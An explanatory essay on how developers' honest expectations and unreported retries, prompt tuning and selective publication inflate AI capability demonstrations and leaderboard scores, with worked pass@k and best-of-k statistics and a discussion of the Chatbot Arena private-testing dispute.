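# How developers' sincere expectations bias the selection of AI capability demonstrations

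## What does a capability demonstration prove?

A capability demonstration shows the public what an AI system can do, through a recorded video, a live demo, a result announced in a blog post or a worked example in a research paper. Developers usually produce these demonstrations themselves, choosing the model, the task, the wording of the instructions and which results to show. A developer who sincerely expects the system to succeed can make each of these choices in good faith and still overstate what it can do. A single success supports only limited conclusions, so the degree of overstatement depends partly on what viewers think the demonstration proves.

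Most of these systems use a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one of them, a process called sampling. As a result, the same prompt can produce correct code one time and broken code the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the output repeatable.

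In practice the output still varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from an AI company, traces the variation to how servers process requests from many users in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally rated tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

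The variation matters more when the model works as an agent, with software that lets it repeatedly run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each, at identical settings, on 500 software problems. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text and led to different solutions. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) compared two runs of one model on web-development tasks at temperature 0, and 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run but failed in the other. They attribute these differences to the agent's surroundings, such as a test server that started more slowly in one run. Their figure probably exaggerates how unstable a single task is, since an agent that failed a task twice lost all the later tasks in the same project.

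### Three claims behind one success

An attempt is one complete run of a system on one task, whether or not anyone reports it. Suppose a company films one attempt in which an agent builds a web application similar to Zeeter, a site where people sign up, post short messages, follow one another and search. Zeeter is a sample project from Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), a test in which models build whole applications from a written description. The agent writes the code and starts the site, then a presenter signs up and posts a message, and everything works. A viewer may now believe any of three things.

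The weakest claim a demonstration can support is an existence claim, that the system did this at least once. The film supports this about as well as film can support anything, and later failures do not refute it. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a scheme for recording what agents do in tests, keeps a separate ledger for behaviours that occurred at least once, and an entry stays there even if nobody can reproduce the behaviour. But the claim covers only what the presenter clicked on, so the film would not reveal a missing search page unless the presenter tried to search. Missing features accounted for 46.7% of failures in applications that had started properly, according to *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the Vals AI test.

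A stronger claim is a rate claim, that the system succeeds in a stated share of attempts at a stated kind of task. An example is that the agent builds a working site of this sort eight times in ten. Checking a rate claim requires knowing how many attempts were made or tasks tried, which a film of one success doesn't show. Even if the company made only one attempt and would have published a failure, the evidence is weak, because an agent that usually fails, succeeding only one time in three, would still have a one-in-three chance of producing the same film.

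An agent can solve far more problems at least once than it solves reliably. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, running on a mid-sized open model, solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt. With five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% all five times. A developer could truthfully say that the agent is able to solve 52.9% of the problems, but a customer who needs the same job done every day would care more about the 15.5%.

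Stronger models show a smaller gap between answering a question correctly once and doing so reliably, at least on easy material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find simple. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related versions of each question. The gap on everyday questions may well be narrower, because Kelly and colleagues built their set from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

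The third belief is that the agent can handle a wider class of tasks, such as building web applications or doing a software developer's job. Repeating the Zeeter film could not establish that, however many times it was done, because every repeat would concern the same site. Results from Tran and colleagues suggest how much performance depends on the application. Their best model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 71.25% of the tests on applications that needed no outside services, but 29.58% on those that had to both send email and take payments. The second figure is imprecise because only seven applications were in that group. Scores have since risen considerably, and by 3 December 2026 the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 83.52% under a stricter pass mark. However, Vals AI still finds no model that consistently delivers applications that pass every test.

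Large test sets have the same problem. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, lists construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure, among the recurring problems. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims reliability should state whose requirements the claim covers, under which conditions, and with what uncertainty. Unlike a benchmark, which covers many tasks, a demonstration often has only one, chosen by the developer.

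### Where selection enters

Between the start of a project and the finished video, a developer makes at least six choices that can tilt the result. They usually come up in this order:

1. Model version: the company films the version that did best in-house, while most customers use a cheaper one.
2. Task: the team asks for a habit tracker and leaves aside a purchasing system with several kinds of user and card payments.
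3. Prompt and settings: the team rewords the instructions until the agent stops forgetting the login page, or allows it an hour where it used to have ten minutes.
4. Retry: the first build crashes, the team starts the agent again, and the second build works.
5. Output: the agent offers four designs for the home page and the video shows the handsomest.
6. Decision to publish: the web application works and gets a video, while a spreadsheet assistant from the same week fails and gets none.

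A comparison between two models depends on which version of each is used. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a 2024 article by Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, examines Anthropic's launch of Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic compared the new model with scores that its rival OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. The current version by then was GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find scores for both.

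The same article gives an example of how settings affect a score. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, obtained by having the model reason in steps. The competing models in the comparison had answered without reasoning in steps, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% under their conditions. OpenAI's caption mentioned the method used for GPT-4o, but a reader could easily miss that the other models had not used it.

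An agent's instructions can affect its performance more than the model does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five features of an agent on four scientific tasks. The information they gave the agent, which ranged from nothing extra to a full recipe for the task, had a larger effect than either the time limit or the size of the model (all the models came from one family). Someone who watches a success without seeing the prompt cannot tell how much of the recipe came from the developer. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of an identical set-up, so chance also played a large part.

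When scores vary this much by chance, retrying can greatly change the result. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes a task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. On the same task, Google's Gemini scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. Qwen would look far better than Gemini in a video of the first runs, but far worse in a video of the third. This is an extreme case, and scores varied less on simpler tasks that involved a single application.

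Developers' choices about what to publish are the hardest for outsiders to see. Chan notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for Claude 3, and wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether this suspicion is correct.

Cherry-picking means selecting favourable results to show after seeing them, with or without an intent to mislead. It includes picking the best of several retries or outputs and publishing only the projects that worked. Choosing the version, task and prompt is a little different, because a developer can do this before any results come in. The choice then narrows the claim without distorting it. If an agent builds habit trackers nine times in ten, a demonstration can accurately report that rate, but it would be a mistake to draw conclusions about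 purchasing systems from it.

### How real footage can mislead

A filmed demonstration is evidence about the attempt it shows. Viewers mostly want to know how other attempts would go, such as their own if they bought the product, and to judge that they need to know how the filmed attempt was selected.

Suppose one agent builds a working site in nine out of ten attempts, another does so in one out of ten, and the developer never alters the footage. If the developer films the first attempt and publishes it whatever happens, the better agent is nine times as likely to appear in a successful film, so a success gives viewers some evidence of which agent they are watching. If the developer instead keeps trying until a site works and publishes only that attempt, both agents end up with a successful film, and the two films may look exactly alike. Viewers then learn that success is possible but almost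 nothing about how common it is.

An unedited recording rules out cuts within the attempt, but it does not show how many attempts came before. A live demo is better in one respect, since the presenter cannot quietly start again in front of an audience. But the presenter can still try as many tasks and prompts as they like in rehearsal and select which ones to show.

### Sincere expectation and deceit

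A sincere expectation is a developer's honest belief, held before the test, about how well the system will do. A team that has watched its agent build dozens of sites expects the next one to work. When the build crashes on camera, the team blames the network connection and starts again. It believes the second take shows how the agent normally performs, and it may be right. But nobody counted the failed takes, and people explain away unwelcome results more readily than welcome ones.

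A sincere developer shows real output from the system, produced as described, and believes that it is representative. This differs from fraud, in which the developer reports an event that never took place, for instance by inventing a score. It also differs from staging, in which something does happen on screen, but the system did not do it in the way viewers think. For example, an engineer types the code in the next room, or the "new" site was ready the day before. In paid advocacy, the speaker praises the system for money and would have done so however it performed.

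In practice, a developer's belief can be both honest and convenient. Developers draw salaries and often own shares in the company, and Eriksson and colleagues count misaligned incentives among the systemic flaws of AI testing. A team that remembers forty failed attempts and presents the forty-first as typical is no longer sincere, even though it has faked nothing. An outsider who has only the video cannot tell that team from one that succeeded on the first try.

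Chan thinks that developers can exaggerate without meaning to deceive, because it is difficult to know how well a model performs, and that outright fraud is rare. This is an informed opinion rather than a count of cases, but the Claude 3 comparison fits it well. Chan considers it reasonable enough that Anthropic used OpenAI's published figures, and agrees from personal use that Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 model of the time. Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but its table made the lead look larger than it was.

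---

This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section. I left out the Leech catalogue because I found no confirmation from you that it can be used. The researcher asked for this in the note on that page, because the tool blocked the arXiv copy of the paper as "not to be used" and returned an instruction not to look for it elsewhere. If you approve it, the catalogue can follow the last paragraph.

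## How far can unreported retries raise an apparent success rate?

Suppose an agent builds a working website in one attempt out of five. A developer who films a single attempt has a 20% chance of recording a success. If the developer retries after each failure, up to ten attempts in total, the chance rises to 89%, although the agent is no better.

The easiest way to work this out is to start from the failures. Call the probability of success in one attempt p, so that an attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k:

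pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.89. The same formula gives the middle columns below.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 50 | Ten successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | under 0.1% |
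| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

Retries help weak systems most, proportionally. Ten attempts make an agent with a 1% success rate almost ten times as likely to produce a successful film, while an agent with a 90% success rate has little left to gain. With fifty attempts, an agent with a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of at least one success, slightly higher than the 90% agent's chance on a single attempt.

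Pass@k is a reasonable measure for some users, such as a programmer with a reliable automatic test who can run an agent ten times and keep whichever program passes. But someone has to recognise the successful attempt, and in a demonstration the developer does that before viewers see anything. A customer who cannot check the output, or cannot undo a wrong payment, needs the single-attempt rate or a stricter measure.

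### Succeeding every time

The stricter measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if the attempts are independent. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. It would need a success rate of about 93% per attempt to have an even chance of doing so, and about 99% to have a 90% chance.

Humanity's First Exam, a set of simple questions from Google researchers, measures the gap between the two ends for current models. Kelly and colleagues arranged its 544 questions in families of four close variants. In one question, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

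The top five models solved 100% of the question families when allowed four tries and 96% to 98% on a single try. They scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 92.4% score was from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on image questions than on text.

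The gap between four-try scores and consistency scores was far wider for weaker models. Kelly and colleagues compare twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including the companies' faster and cheaper ones. All twelve scored between 98.5% and 100% when allowed four tries, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Someone who saw only the four-try scores would conclude that the worst model was almost as good as the best.

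### When attempts are not independent

The formula for pass@k often overestimates how much retries help, because a failure usually suggests that the task is hard for the system. If an agent has never learned to connect a site to a payment service, the tenth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. Allowing for this, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 minus the product of the chance that the first attempt fails, the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on.

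An agent that solves half of the tasks 40% of the time and never solves the other half succeeds in 20% of attempts on average. Given ten attempts at a randomly chosen task, it succeeds at least once about 50% of the time, compared with 89% if every task had the same 20% success rate. In the extreme case, where the agent always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying does not raise the success rate.

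Measured results fall between these extremes. Bjarnason and colleagues tested a coding agent that solved an average of 34.4% of problems per attempt. If the problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the agent would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%. Retries helped less than the simple formula predicts, and the agent was more consistent than its average suggests, because some problems were easy for it and others nearly impossible.

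This limits how much a developer can gain by retrying a task picked at random, but it matters less in a demonstration, where the developer chooses the task and can drop one that never works. Dependence between attempts can also raise the chance of an eventual success above what the formula gives for the first attempt's success rate, because a developer who rewords the prompt after each failure may make each attempt more likely to succeed than the last.

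### What a viewer can infer from one success

Viewers have to work backwards from the success they see to an estimate of p. Their estimate depends on what they believed beforehand. A simple starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and so has an average of 0.5. The viewer then weights each rate by the chance that an agent with that rate would have produced what the viewer saw, and takes the new average.

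| What the viewer knows | Weight given to each p | New estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| The first attempt succeeded, and the developer would have published a failure | p | 0.67 |
| An attempt succeeded, out of up to ten that the developer did not disclose | 1 − (1 − p)^10 | 0.54 |
| The tenth attempt succeeded after nine disclosed failures | p(1 − p)^9 | 0.17 |

The calculation behind 0.54 assumes that the developer stops at the first success and publishes nothing if all ten attempts fail. The weight for each value of p is the probability of publication, 1 − (1 − p)^10, which averages 10/11 over all values of p. The average of p times the weight is 1/2 − 1/132, or 65/132. Dividing 65/132 by 10/11 gives 13/24, or about 0.54.

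If up to k attempts were possible, the same steps give an estimate of (k + 3) / (2(k + 2)). The film therefore raises the estimate above 0.5 by 1 / (2(k + 2)), which is 0.17 for a single attempt, 0.07 for up to five and 0.04 for up to ten. The increase is three quarters smaller with up to ten possible attempts than with only one.

The prior changes the exact numbers but not the pattern. A more sceptical viewer might start by expecting an average success rate of 0.2 and consider higher rates progressively less likely.

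For that viewer the three estimates come to 0.33, 0.25 and 0.13. (The prior here is proportional to (1 − p)^3.)

In the earlier example, one agent succeeds nine times in ten and the other once in ten, so a successful film of a single attempt favours the better agent by nine to one. If the developer had up to ten attempts, the better agent is almost certain to succeed at least once and the worse one does so 65% of the time, so a successful film favours the better agent by only about three to two.

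If a sincere developer has lost count of its failed takes, viewers will estimate its agent's success rate at 0.54, however good the agent is. Disclosing nine failures would lower that estimate to 0.17, so a developer with a poor record has little reason to publish its number of attempts unless its rivals must too.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Many announcements report a score instead of a single success. Best-of-k selection, which means making k attempts and reporting only the best, inflates these scores too. A measured score depends on both the system's ability and luck, such as getting an easy batch of questions. The highest of several scores probably benefited from good luck, so on average it overstates what the system would score next time.

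*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any kind of random variation, the highest of several independent scores is higher on average than a single score. Let F be the probability that one score falls below some level. The highest of N independent scores falls below that level only if all of them do, which has probability F^N. Unless F is 0 or 1, F^N is smaller than F, so the highest score is less likely than a single score to fall below the level. Since this is true at every level where scores vary, the highest score has a higher average.

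How far the best score exceeds the average depends mainly on the spread of the scores. If they follow a bell curve, the best of two attempts exceeds the average by 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of spread) on average, the best of ten by 1.54, and the best of fifty by 2.25. Doubling the spread doubles the bias, while increasing the number of attempts from ten to fifty raises it by less than half.

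Suppose a model can answer 70% of a large pool of questions, and a developer tests it ten times, each time on a hundred fresh questions from the pool. The scores have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so the best of the ten would average about 77%. With a thousand questions per test, the best would average about 72%. Longer tests therefore reduce the bias even if the developer reports only the best score.

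### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues studied this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by public vote. In each battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 11 points to just under 52%.

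The site also let developers test unreleased models under code names. Developers saw the scores privately and could withdraw any model, so they could enter many variants and publish only the one that scored best. Most of the researchers behind the study worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they say their experience with the leaderboard prompted the investigation.

Their data cover about two million battles, 243 public models and 42 developers. Because the site's published records left out private models, the researchers also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who they were. Replies from models with code names such as "kronus" and "goose" described them as Llama, trained by Meta.

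In this way the researchers traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They traced ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had 43 if the separate image leaderboard is included. These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who trained it and the researchers could not trace 14 other variants to a developer. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

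The researchers never saw the private variants' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained and instead used simulations to estimate what such testing could achieve. One simulated variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. Twenty variants raised it by about 50 points, according to the main text, although a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several private variants, while the rival entered only one.

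They also submitted real models. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers entered only two copies of the smaller model to avoid taking up more of the volunteers' time.

Private testing also gives developers the prompts that visitors send to their models. When the researchers went from one variant to three, they collected more than three times as many prompts. They also trained one model on three mixtures of data. On a set of Arena-style prompts, it won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model when the mixture had no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on a general knowledge test did not improve, which suggests that it had mostly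 learned to do well on Arena-style prompts.

### What the dispute turns on

The team behind the leaderboard, now called Arena, disputed several of these findings. It said its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes.

The reply's main objection concerned the size of the bias. By its analysis, testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would raise the best score by only about 11 points, and that gain would fade as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied the reply, criticises the first version of the simulation for mixing noise from a limited number of votes with real differences between variants. The note argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's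 job.

Singh and colleagues now treat the two separately in an appendix. For identical variants, they estimate that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and that picking the best of 50 would add 17.7 points. Their formula overestimates this gain, which is about 14 points if scores follow a bell curve. That is close to Arena's 11, so Singh and colleagues hardly disagree with Arena about identical variants.

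The gains are large only when the variants' true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues put the gain from choosing the best of 50 at about 56 points, although the exact bell-curve value is about 47. About 43 of those 47 points reflect the chosen variant's greater appeal to Arena voters, and only about 4 reflect luck.

| Best of 50 variants, 3,000 votes each | Identical variants | Variants that differ by about 20 points |
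|---|---|---|
| Gain estimated by Singh and colleagues | 17.7 points | about 56 points |
| Gain simulated by Arena | about 11 points | no estimate |
| Exact gain for a bell curve | about 14 points | about 47 points |
| Part of the exact gain due to luck | about 14 points | about 4 points |

The 43 points are a real advantage for someone who will use the variant that earned the score, at least on the kinds of prompts that Arena visitors write. But they are misleading for someone who takes the score as typical of the developer's models, or who gets a different version. They also distort comparisons between companies if one has chosen from 27 variants and another has entered its only candidate.

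Llama 4 illustrates the risk of getting a different version from the one that was ranked. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it listed was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did much worse when it was added to the leaderboard.

The real submissions are weaker evidence than the simulations. Arena pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals (the ranges within which their true scores probably lie). Each interval extended about 20 points either way, so chance would often produce a 17-point gap. The experiment confirms that noise can move a model past several others, but not that the effect is large. Even the two different versions had slightly overlapping intervals, so some of their 38-point gap may also be luck.

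Arena is right that new votes dilute the luck in a model's first score, but this takes time. If a model enters with 3,000 votes from the selection stage and collects another 3,000 after release, its combined score still includes about half of the original luck, while a launch announcement that quotes the first score includes all of it.

### What the leaderboard has changed

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader but less precise rule, introduced on 18 September 2025. Any model first tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes after release, but the rule doesn't specify how many.

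Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, also addresses switched versions. A developer that wants a score listed before its model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A developer cannot stop a public model's test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

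Arena has become more open about which models it retires, but it now promises to share less of its vote data. It keeps a public list of models retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had earlier found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, while only 47 were officially listed as retired. An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, promised to share all the vote data behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) promised only portions of the data.

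Arena has not adopted the two changes that would most directly limit selection. Singh and colleagues proposed permanently publishing every tested variant's score and strictly limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. The October 2026 policy still lets developers test several variants, with no fixed limit, and shares the results with them privately. A score can also count as stable after as few as 1,000 votes, although most models get more. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 25 points from luck alone, and leaderboard readers would have only the preliminary tag as a warning.

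## When does improving a prompt become fitting it to the test?

Before filming a demonstration, a developer usually rewords the instructions to the system after seeing its outputs, which is called prompt iteration. Suppose an agent builds the message-posting site from the earlier example but leaves out the login page. The developer reads the agent's log, adds a sentence asking for a login page and runs the agent again. Login now works but search returns nothing, so the developer adds a sentence about search. On the sixth run everything works, and the developer can start filming.

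Some of the added sentences bring out ability the agent already had. "Open every page and test it before you finish" would probably help with any website. Getting a system to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and it is a normal part of using these systems well. Other sentences fit the prompt to the one task being demonstrated. An instruction to store posts in a particular database table may fix this site but not help with a booking system. The sixth run may also have succeeded by luck, because every rewording also gives the agent another try.

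The successful run looks the same in all three cases. The developer also tends to be satisfied and stop there, so the final prompt often isn't tested again.

### Trying the frozen prompt on new tasks

A developer can separate elicitation from fitting by freezing the prompt and running it on held-out tasks, which are kept unseen while the prompt and settings are chosen. The developer should also run the original prompt on these tasks for comparison. If the new prompt raises the success rate from 40% to 90% on ten rehearsed sites, but from 40% to 60% on a hundred unseen ones, about 20 points of the improvement carry over to new sites, and the other 30 come from fitting or luck.

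A good part of the gain from improving a prompt often carries over to new tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an automatic search for better instructions that used 24 tasks to choose between candidates. On 500 held-out tasks, which shared no topics with anything the search had used, the chosen prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain on the original 24 tasks was larger, and the paper attributes the difference to choosing between prompts using so few tasks and a noisy judge.

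Tuning can also lower a prompt's score. In *MAGE* (2026), a program called GEPA, which rewrites prompts after examining failures, worked from 30 examples. Its prompts scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%.

Held-out tasks lose their value as a test once their results influence the prompt. In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the tuning process received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. If a developer tries the frozen prompt on new sites, reads the failures and rewords it again, they therefore need another set of sites to test the new version.

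The development set must also be large enough to distinguish between prompts. Two prompts in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores on 120 held-out examples differed by 8.3 points.

A task that is new to the person writing the prompt can still resemble the model's training data. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the foundation's earlier puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the puzzles nor the code. The foundation concludes that the model had probably trained on a lot of such material. It warns that even private tasks can give inflated scores if they closely resemble public ones.

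### Choosing among twenty equally good prompts

A developer can fit a prompt to the test without ever reading a failure, by trying several wordings and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose 20 wordings are equally good, and the system's true success rate with each is 50%. The developer scores each wording on 50 tasks.

A score based on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7.1 percentage points. If the 20 scores varied independently, the highest would exceed the average by about 1.87 standard deviations, or 13 points. The winning wording would therefore score about 63% on these tasks and about 50% on new ones.

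In practice, all 20 wordings are tested on the same 50 tasks, which reduces the expected overstatement. Some tasks are easy enough to solve under any wording, and others are too hard under all of them. If the set happens to contain too many easy tasks, all 20 scores rise together, so no wording gains an advantage. The set is equally likely to contain too many hard tasks, so this shared luck adds no bias on average. The bias comes only from luck that differs between wordings. If ρ is the correlation between two wordings' results on the same task, the expected overstatement is 13 points multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

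In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions in 12 wordings and had people judge the answers. Agreement between wordings ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 across the six sets of questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using these values as estimates of ρ cuts the overstatement from 13 points to between 6 and 8. The overstatement would be larger for an agent whose results also vary from run to run, because the wordings don't share that variation.

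The example assumes that all the wordings are equally good. If some are better, part of the winner's lead is real. But a developer who reads the failures and writes instructions to fix them can fit the prompt to the test much more closely than one who picks from a ready-made list.

### Experiments with automatic rewording

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, automated the developer's routine. In each of about twenty rounds, a Qwen model received its current instructions and four failures, then wrote four new versions of the instructions. The program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small, fixed set of tasks. Hu and Tang also measured the results on 600 held-out tasks. The tasks were classifying questions and messages from bank customers, and solving school mathematics problems.

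In the main study, which was planned in writing beforehand, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher on 16 selection tasks than on held-out tasks. With 256 selection tasks, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The model never saw the selection tasks, because the failures it read came from a separate pool, so choosing the winners on the same few tasks was enough to inflate the score.

Most of the real improvement came early. When a newer Qwen model started from a single sentence of instructions, it gained 37 to 39 points on held-out questions, nearly all of it in the first round. Later rewrites usually made things worse. Hu and Tang therefore also started from prompts that were already good, using both their own program and GEPA:

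| What was tuned | Selection tasks | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen loop, classifying questions | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen loop, classifying questions | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen loop, bank messages | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen loop, bank messages | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, classifying questions | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, classifying questions | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
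| GEPA, bank messages | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A developer who saw only the 16 selection tasks would have sincerely reported a large improvement in every case. Hu and Tang tested small models on short tasks and did not test agents. They expect the overstatement to grow when results also vary from run to run.

Scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 tasks not used in the tuning eliminated the average bias and took a tenth as many runs as the tuning. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so confirming a gain of only a few points would take several hundred tasks.

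The overstatement is smaller on larger tests with fewer candidates. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on university-level maths and law questions. On average, reporting the best-scoring prompt gave results 1 to 3 points above their reference value. Some of that gap is not luck, because the reference blends all the shortlisted prompts and the winner may really be better than the rest. They also distinguish identifying the prompt that looked best from estimating how well the tuning method works on new tasks, which is what a customer who plans to tune a prompt for their own business needs to know.

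### How much wording alone can change

Early language models were very sensitive to wording. In a 2021 experiment recounted in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), small changes to the prompt could shift performance by up to 30%. Newer models are less sensitive on average, though this varies by model.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. The least favourable type of paraphrase lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 5.7. Typing errors and similar noise lowered the scores more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. This matters for demonstrations because customers' prompts are less tidy than the ones developers film. The comparison used one run per question, so some of the change may be random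 variation.

Models that reason at length before answering may hardly react to a prompt's wording. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another described an expert's method, and a third asked for only a letter. None of the models showed a significant difference between the three prompts on 1,037 questions.

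The perfect score in Ku's title nevertheless depended on the prompt. It came from a separate test of 77 questions, on which Kimi K2 Thinking scored 100%, 98.7% and 96.1% with the three prompts. On the larger set, it scored 97.2% with the prompt that had produced the perfect score. If its errors were independent, it would get all 77 questions right about 11% of the time at that rate. Six larger models with three prompts each had 18 chances of a perfect score, and three of them succeeded. Ku published all 18 results. An announcement showing only the perfect score would have supported the claim that the model can get every question right, but it would have looked like evidence of how often the model does so.

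Some apparent sensitivity to the prompt comes from the scoring. Hua and colleagues found that rigid scoring rules often rejected correct answers that came in an unexpected form. One model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts under such rules, but barely changed when another language model judged the answers.

A model's average score can stay stable across prompt wordings even when its results on individual questions change. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, at least one of the 12 wordings changed the verdict on 27% of questions. On a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Gains and losses largely cancel out over a whole test, but a demonstration often shows only one task, and the developer can pick a wording that works for it.

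In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured how many problems models solve when any successful wording counts. They produced about 20 versions of each problem on average and used a language model to check that the answer stayed the same. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 61.8% in their original wording and 93.6% in at least one version. Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, went from 9.0% to 46.6%. No single prompt would achieve those higher scores, because the best wording differed from problem to problem. Each version also gave the model another attempt, so the effect resembles that of retries. All eight models were fairly small and open, and the figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

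### The comparison with p-hacking

P-hacking means adjusting data or analysis until a result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) argue that researchers who use language models to analyse data can do something similar by rewording the prompt until the model's output supports their hypothesis. They call this PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", and note that researchers may do it without realising.

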